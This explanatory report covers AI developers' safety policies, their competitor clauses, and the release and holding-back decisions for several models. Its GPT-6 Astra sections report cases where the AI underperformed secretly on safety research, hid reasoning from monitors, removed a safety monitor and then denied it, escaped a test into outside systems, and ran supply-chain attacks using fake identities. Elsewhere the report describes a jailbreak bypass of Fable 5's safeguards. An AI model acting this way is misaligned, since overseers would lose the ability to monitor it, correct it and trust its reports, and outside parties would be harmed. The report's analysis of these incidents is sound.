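Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It must have an outside reviewer examine its next Risk Report, a regular public assessment of its models' dangers, if the report covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It must also follow the commitments about competitors described below. These duties apply to particular models, so a determination about future models may not trigger them yet.

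### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Each company's rules also take its rivals into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report on the change, attributes it to growing competitive pressure.

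Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.4, by contrast, gives Anthropic no unconditional duty to delay except in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one over the threshold for automated research.

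- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

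When OpenAI can't confirm what a rival has done, its rules keep its requirements in place, while Anthropic's rules don't require it to delay if it lacks such confirmation. Developers rarely know what their rivals have done. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgement.

Evidence about every competitor is especially hard to get. Suppose four rivals matter and Anthropic is 80% sure of each one's precautions. If its doubts are independent, it is only 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴). To be 90% sure of all four, it would need to be more than 97% sure of each. A single secretive rival would be enough to keep the commitment from applying.

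A rule like OpenAI's has a different weakness, because it compares a release with a level of risk that other developers' releases have already raised. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and a careless developer's release raises it to 5%. Attackers now have a capable model, so each similar release after that adds only half a percentage point. Five more developers could each truthfully say that they had added little, yet the chance would reach 7.5%. Requiring each of them to stay safer than the least safe developer would slow this increase but not prevent it.

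Anthropic has a partial safeguard against the same reasoning. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the trust that elects some of its directors must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish how it thinks its precautions compare with its competitors' and acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk.

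Google DeepMind's position is less definite. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the current rules, reports that the company believes its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. In the February 2025 version, the company went further and said its own adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

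### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

Anthropic's original policy is the clearest example of a promise to stop. The table traces its wording.

| Date | Version | Anthropic's words about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
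| February 2026 | 3.0 | The company drops the unconditional commitment |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | "we would strongly consider pausing", even where no commitment applies |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported in February that the company had removed explicit references to pausing from its policy. The current version explicitly includes pausing as an option, but no longer as a general duty. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

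In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that depends entirely on the company's own judgment.

OpenAI had earlier changed its rules in a similar direction, but in other ways. Under its first framework, from December 2023, it scored models at four risk levels after adding safeguards, and could release only those at medium or below. Under version 2, it uses two levels and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also dropped persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, from the dangers that trigger safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, accepts that society must deal with some of that danger but argues that OpenAI should still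 have tracked it.

### Is a rule worth much if its author can rewrite it?

Critics say that companies drop commitments just when keeping them would become burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance. The loss of trust matters for any later agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals who trust each other too little never stop.

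The timing of smaller changes supports the critics. Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its safety policy eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed its stronger security standard. The revision removed the requirement to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was sensible, since it was mainly worried about many people getting unguarded access, which is easier to do by tricking the model than by stealing it. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would have found this reason convincing if it hadn't been about to release a model.

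Companies wrote the early rules before anyone had tried to follow them. Anthropic's review of its first year under its rules lists several small failures. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Although this relaxed a deadline Anthropic had missed, it was probably an improvement, because a rushed test that misses a danger is worse than a late one.

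Holden Karnofsky, who argued for version 3.0 inside Anthropic, thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake in the first place, and that a company does better to set public goals and report on its progress. Anthropic now does this in a roadmap, which it says it will try not to weaken merely because it has missed a goal. Its later revisions in 2026 strengthened some checks and weakened another. In April it gave the trust power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to say so when it removes material from a public report, but it also limited the complete version to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

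The reply works well for changes to tests and definitions, where the company had learned something about how to measure danger. It works less well for the dropped duty to pause, which Anthropic justified mainly by its competitors' behaviour. Earlier versions already had clauses about competition, so companies had expected it from the start. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the change among his reasons to doubt the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei answered by pointing to costly decisions such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't let a rival or a regulator predict when it will do so next, as a commitment is meant to.

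### Why not set a number?

A numerical limit on risk would be harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "strong argument". Koessler and colleagues argue that it would also apply directly to what people care about, the chance of harm. A company that sets a capability threshold also accepts some risk, but it doesn't have to state how much. The researchers therefore propose that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then use that figure to set its capability thresholds.

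An example shows both the appeal and the problem. Suppose a company will accept an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It believes that 50 people a year try to carry one out, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance is then about 0.05%. If the model multiplies each person's chance by *f*, and safeguards keep it from helping nine out of ten of them, the increase is

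0.05% × 0.1 × (*f* − 1)

This stays within the limit as long as *f* is no more than 3. So the company should not release a model that more than triples a novice's chance of success, which is a capability threshold it can test for.

But if each attacker's chance of success without AI is really 1 in 10,000, the highest acceptable *f* falls to 1.2. A model with the 1.4-fold effect estimated in the laboratory trial of novices would pass under the first assumption and fail under the second, and no one has good data on the chance of success without AI. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues don't want the threshold alone to decide releases. They think it could influence decisions more directly if estimates become more reliable. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to set it.

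Anthropic said in February 2026 that its Risk Reports would quantify risk across its deployed models, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims about misaligned models in words rather than numbers. It calls one danger "very unlikely" and another "somewhat unlikely", and rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". One careful reader could take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 10% and another 40%, and they could disagree about whether the company should have gone ahead.

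## What happened when developers released under doubt?

Developers' safety rules leave the final release decision to the company's judgement. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, companies released a model despite having reason to hesitate. Two of these releases went wrong within days, one has caused no known disaster in more than a year, and evidence on the fourth is still coming in.

### The GPT-4o update that pleased its testers

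On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. In one stage of training, a model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

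Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Users also liked the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

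The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the update was sound, because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn them. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that expert testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a fifth of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 22%. If a flattering model is as likely as a sound one to do well in the A/B test, a good result leaves the chance at 22%. OpenAI treated the good result as outweighing the testers' warning.

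By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hosted the model, so it could switch every user back in less than a week. But it could not take back the advice people had already received, and it acknowledged that many now used ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions.

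OpenAI also changed its release process. It had used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress, and a bad result would not normally have stopped a launch. The company promised to let these problems block future releases, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results looked good.

### Grok's new instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on Musk's social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks, praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

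In an apology four days later, xAI blamed the instructions the bot received on X, not the underlying model. For 16 hours, an update had made Grok follow old instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about causing offence, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please, which is similar to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

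xAI already knew that a few lines of text could change Grok's public behaviour. In May 2025 the bot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. It could not have known exactly how the July instructions would work across millions of real posts, but a trial on a sample of recent posts, including hostile ones, would probably have exposed the problem. Its apology did not describe any such trial.

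xAI's reasons for going ahead are less well documented than OpenAI's. Musk had complained that Grok's answers were too politically correct, and he announced on 4 July that the company had improved it significantly. Making Grok blunter was therefore part of the aim, so a tester who objected to its tone would have been objecting to something xAI intended.

xAI paid little for the failure in the short run. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, without the report on safety testing that leading developers usually publish. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content. Within a week of the posts, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI. The department had probably settled on its suppliers before the episode, so the award doesn't show that it ignored the posts. It does show that a public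 scandal need not cost a developer its largest customers.

### Weights that OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in the summer of 2025. It postponed the release in June, then postponed it indefinitely in July, the week the model was due. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Silicon UK).

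OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hurry. DeepSeek's cheap open models had drawn wide attention in January, and Alibaba and Baidu had since started releasing open models too. OpenAI reportedly wanted its model to be better than all of theirs.

Testing the model only as released would have shown too little, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing or to get better at a dangerous task. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained it as an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They made versions of the larger model that did not refuse and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded a version for success on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained a version on contests in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

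The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model from another company scored close to the retrained version without any such training. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but would not substantially advance it. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method and suggested changes, many of which OpenAI adopted. It released the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, less than a month after the second delay.

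The tests are better evidence than OpenAI had in the GPT-4o case because the researchers looked for the worst result they could produce, and OpenAI has more skill and computing power than nearly any attacker. But the tests covered only the training methods of mid-2025. The weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and someone may yet find a better method. The comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring because o3 had already beaten most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. Each developer can in turn make the comparison with other open models, while the total danger keeps growing.

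OpenAI applied a stricter rule to its open model than to hosted models. In July 2025 it had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Users could remove any safeguards from an open model, so the model itself had to fall below the High threshold. Extra testing is also worth more before a release that can't be reversed, so a few more weeks were easy to justify.

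No one has publicly traced a major disaster to the two models. That is weak evidence, since OpenAI cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded. Other open models have also overtaken them, so an attacker in 2026 would have little reason to choose a model from August 2025. UK AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

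### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this rating, confirmed it on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections.

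OpenAI knew from expert-led tests that Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The company worried that criminals might use this ability and that the model might attack something without being asked to. Some of OpenAI's models had done the latter in July, when they broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

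OpenAI added protections against both dangers. It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Over five independent attempts of this kind, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would fall from 93% to 36%. Backup protections include classifiers, tighter limits for accounts that look risky, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions during tool use and can stop its work. OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

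#### Better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements in how well the model stays within its instructions. The table compares the two models on tests of this. OpenAI designed most of these tests to be difficult and ran them without the safeguards in customers' versions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task when the hacking task was very hard | 55.4% | 0% |
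| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access block | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |
| Falsified data in a research task set by Apollo Research | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

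The coding tasks came from real work by OpenAI's staff, so they are probably the closest to ordinary use. Astra misbehaved seriously in about one task in 1,600, less than half of Sol's rate. The number of serious incidents could still rise if people gave Astra far more tasks than they gave Sol. Each incident could also do more damage, because Astra is much better at breaking into systems.

The system card also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra wrote less of it, left out incriminating details more often and could control what it wrote far better. When testers told both models to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly every case from Sol but fewer than 11% from Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried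 to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as what it wrote caught almost all of the openly destructive sabotage that testers told it to attempt. Astra also seemed unable to hide the long reasoning that complicated tasks require. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because it looks the same as an honest failure.

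OpenAI released Astra because it had behaved better than Sol, and OpenAI regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. The weakness in this argument is that the evidence of good behaviour came from tests, and Astra was more likely than Sol to suspect a test. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the cases where either model had voiced a suspicion and still found 57% fewer serious incidents for Astra. This check is useful, but it can't remove cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down, and Astra writes down less.

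Outside testers had little time to settle the matter. Apollo Research, which had three days, found signs of suspicion in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. It said the low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI did not finish testing how well Astra could be monitored during long tasks.

There was still a reasonable case for release. Without Astra, customers would have kept using Sol, which misbehaved more often in nearly every test. Replacing Sol made the world safer only if Astra's better conduct removes more danger than its greater skill adds. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but did three times as much damage each time, the expected harm would be 50% higher. OpenAI published measurements of Astra's skill and conduct, but no estimate of the damage its misbehavior could do.

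#### What has come out since

Doubts about Astra appeared immediately. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that it was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked (Transformer). Days after the launch, Pachocki warned of "unchecked alien intelligence" in an essay and asked other developers to work together on monitoring, according to The Stack. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a test without failures does not establish that a model will behave well elsewhere.

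At the end of September, UK AISI published test results very different from those OpenAI got with planted targets. Models faced a hard hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

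Clearer instructions made such attacks much rarer. In UK AISI's pre-launch tests, Astra made them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to block this behaviour, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might act differently in real use. But the results undercut the claim that Astra stays within its task better than Sol. Its improved conduct probably did not extend to a situation that OpenAI's own tests had not covered.

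Two reports have since described problems in OpenAI's own use of the model. On 6 October, an Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying some code, then wrongly said that it had not (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). OpenAI did not class the incident among its most severe, but had no satisfying explanation for it. The finding that Williams had feared came in November. Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, and OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). Before the launch, UK AISI had found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

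UK AISI also tested Astra on a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run it completed, at a typical cost of $429, while Sol failed every time (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). This supports OpenAI's Critical rating, but the tests ran with safeguards off and no security staff watching, and a set-up mistake gave the model an easier start than the testers intended.

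The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. It expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. The limits on Astra's strongest skills may therefore be most useful for giving defenders several extra months.

None of these reports describes a criminal using Astra for a major attack.

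### Why a good outcome does not vindicate a gamble

If a developer makes five releases, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. After five such successes, its executives may come to believe that critics exaggerated the risk.

A run of safe releases is weak evidence that a developer's risks are low. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a developer's releases carry a 10% risk each or a 1% risk each. The developer would get through five releases safely 95% of the time if the risk were 1%, and 59% of the time if it were 10%. After five safe releases, the outsider should therefore raise the probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.59), or 62%. Reaching 95% would take 31 safe releases in a row. Few developers have made that many comparable releases, and their models change so much that past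 releases are a poor guide to the next one.

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know the decision maker could not have foreseen the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), where they described medical decisions and gambles to students and varied only the outcome. The students thought better of the reasoning when the outcome was good, though those who were asked said outcomes should not affect their judgement.

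In the earlier example, the fast and slow paths have the same expected value, but nine times in ten the fast developer gets 20 while the cautious one gets 10. An investor who compared the two companies afterwards would usually conclude that the reckless one had better managers. A board that rewarded results would promote people who take such gambles until a gamble failed.

A bad outcome likewise does not prove that the decision was bad. A developer that accepted only a 1% risk each time would still have a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 releases. The GPT-4o release was a poor decision because OpenAI had a relevant warning, no test that could check it, and little to lose by waiting a few days. It would have been a poor decision even if users had never noticed the flattery. The open-weight release was a much better decision because OpenAI looked hard for the danger before taking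 a step it could not reverse. It would still be the better decision if someone misused the model next year in a way that nobody could have predicted.

Astra's first three months are also weak evidence of safety, because a rare harm may not occur in so short a time. The later findings about its behaviour matter more, because they are direct evidence of whether OpenAI's reasons for releasing it were sound.

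### Which releases people remember

Two of these four releases failed quickly, but four cases can't show how often doubtful releases fail, because people are more likely to write about the ones that go wrong. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and only the April 2025 update became famous. Testers may well have had misgivings about some of the others, but nobody had a reason to publish them.

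Doubtful releases can seem to fail far more often than they do if the public is more likely to learn about the doubts after a failure. Suppose that companies make 100 doubtful releases and 10 of them fail. If the public learns about the doubts in 80% of the failures and 5% of the successes, it will hear about 8 failures and, on average, 4.5 successes. Failures would make up 64% of the known cases, although only 10% of the releases failed.

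Other harms go unnoticed, which biases the record in the opposite direction. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery because it was absurd, and they could share screenshots of it. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might give worse advice to millions of people for a year without anyone noticing. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's underperformance on safety research, and the company found it only because it went back and looked. Some releases that count as successes may therefore have caused harm that nobody has found.

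Developers also differ in how much they reveal. Three of the four cases here come from OpenAI, largely because it published its test results, its reasons and some of its mistakes. When a company releases a model without a safety report, outsiders have little to criticise unless something goes visibly wrong, as it did with Grok. Counting known incidents would therefore make a company look more reckless for being more open.

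## What happened when developers held a model back or limited access?

Developers have held back language models since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI did so repeatedly in 2026, but what they delayed varied. Delaying a release keeps a model from outsiders, though staff may still use it. Delaying internal deployment limits staff use as well. Pausing training stops the company from making its next models stronger, but customers keep the models they already have.

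| Model | What the developer held back | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Public release | From April | Under three months, until a version with stronger safeguards came out |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public release, withdrawn after launch | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Public release | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
| OpenAI's latest models | Training | Between July and 18 August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
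| Anthropic's unreleased models | Training | Disclosed around 1 September | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's most capable models | Training and internal use | Announced 25 September, ended 1 October | At least six days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Announced 28 September | Never released; replaced in November |
| Anthropic's newest models | Public release, and full internal use of one model | Announced 30 November | Six weeks, possibly more |

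### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. In April the company gave it to outside defenders, but not to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

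Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model and promised up to $100 million in free use, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. This gave defenders a chance to repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool. With the model, Mozilla made 271 fixes to Firefox, about ten times as many as with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards, and in the last month it doubled the number of people working on them. On 9 June it released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

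Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The company may have improved its safeguards or lowered its standards. The test results suggest that the safeguards improved, since the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

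Rivals caught up quickly with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, while writing about a third as many tokens. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Any head start that Anthropic could give defenders was therefore likely to be short, whatever it decided about its own model.

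### Two restrictions at the government's insistence

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

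The letter did not explain the danger in detail. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested these findings, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

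If Anthropic's test was sound, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But the government had reason to worry about more than those few flaws, since a working bypass shows that the safeguards have gaps, and someone might find a larger one. Anthropic agreed that more bypasses would turn up and that no developer can prevent them all. It said withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a clear and fair legal process.

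During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. If one request in 10,000 came from an attacker, a classifier that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of other requests would stop 99 attacks and about 20,000 harmless requests out of every million. Only about one blocked request in 200 would be an attack. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

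On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies instead of the public (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI said it did not want such limits to become the "long-term default", because they kept the best tools from users and defenders. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

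Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied OpenAI had needed permission, citing an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing of AI models. The order instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also called its limited preview voluntary, but the government had shut down a rival's product two weeks earlier, which must have made its request hard to refuse.

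The restrictions overlapped, so neither company gained much from the other's delay. GPT-5.6 reached the public eight days after Fable 5 came back.

### How long should defenders go first?

In April, Anthropic gave defenders a head start but did not say how long it should last. *The Oracle's Gambit*, a July 2026 paper by four computer scientists, models the release as a three-player game to try to calculate the best length.

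The developer moves first by choosing a window, the number of weeks during which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48-week game.

Defenders and attackers then compete over up to three software flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and all have it after nine weeks. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, but can also work backwards from a patch once it ships. A working exploit does one unit of damage per week if nobody has installed the patch, and proportionally less as people install it.

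The developer wants to limit the damage but also loses something from each week of delay:

developer's payoff = defenders' welfare − 0.05 × weeks of delay

Defenders' welfare is a negative number that combines the damage with a small penalty for each step they take. The researchers solve the game backwards from its final week to find the best play for both sides under every possible window, then pick the window with the highest payoff for the developer.

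#### The numbers and where they come from

How fast each side moves depends on the chance that a step succeeds in a given week. Nobody can observe these chances directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, from a malware specialist to a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the same benchmark results and estimated the chances for five models.

The panel's average estimate of the chance of finding a flaw rose from 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for Mythos Preview. The estimates also rose from 14% to 26% for writing an exploit, from 24% to 31% for writing a patch and from 29% to 37% for testing it. The estimate for writing an exploit nearly doubled, by far the largest proportional increase.

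A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps in this way, and allowing one week to ship the patch, gives the average times for a single flaw. These figures leave out attackers who work backwards from a patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have a working exploit after | Defenders ship a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
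| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If attackers and defenders both get the better model, the attackers' lead doubles from a week and a half to three weeks. If only defenders get it, the patch comes a week and a half before the exploit.

With two flaws, the best choice is to give defenders access 24 weeks before the public. Compared with an immediate public release, this raises defenders' welfare by 3.48 units and reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, while the developer loses 1.2 units from the delay (0.05 per week). With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. When the researchers randomly varied the estimates to reflect the panel's disagreements, letting defenders go first was the best choice in 80% of cases for the smallest step between models and 95% for the step to Mythos Preview.

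#### What favours a long window

Much depends on the developer's loss from each week of delay, which the researchers could not measure. They set it at 0.05, only 5% of the damage that one exploit does in a week to unprotected users. They chose this value from the range in which a limited window did better than either extreme in a trial run. If the loss were 0.5 a week instead, a 24-week window would lose the developer 12 units to save 3.48, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile.

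The game also assumes that attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere during the window. UK AISI estimates that open models match the hacking ability that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. The window lasts 168 days, or about five and a half months, so an open model could end the defenders' advantage before the developer releases its own. Any further delay would then hurt the developer without protecting anyone.

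Every defender in the game has the model from the first day, but Project Glasswing reached only roughly 50 organisations. The game's attackers want to do as much damage as possible and lose nothing by doing it, which the researchers acknowledge exaggerates the harm. Both assumptions make an exclusive head start look more valuable than it is. Defenders in the game can also see exactly how far the attackers have got, but the researchers argue that this does not change which kind of release is best.

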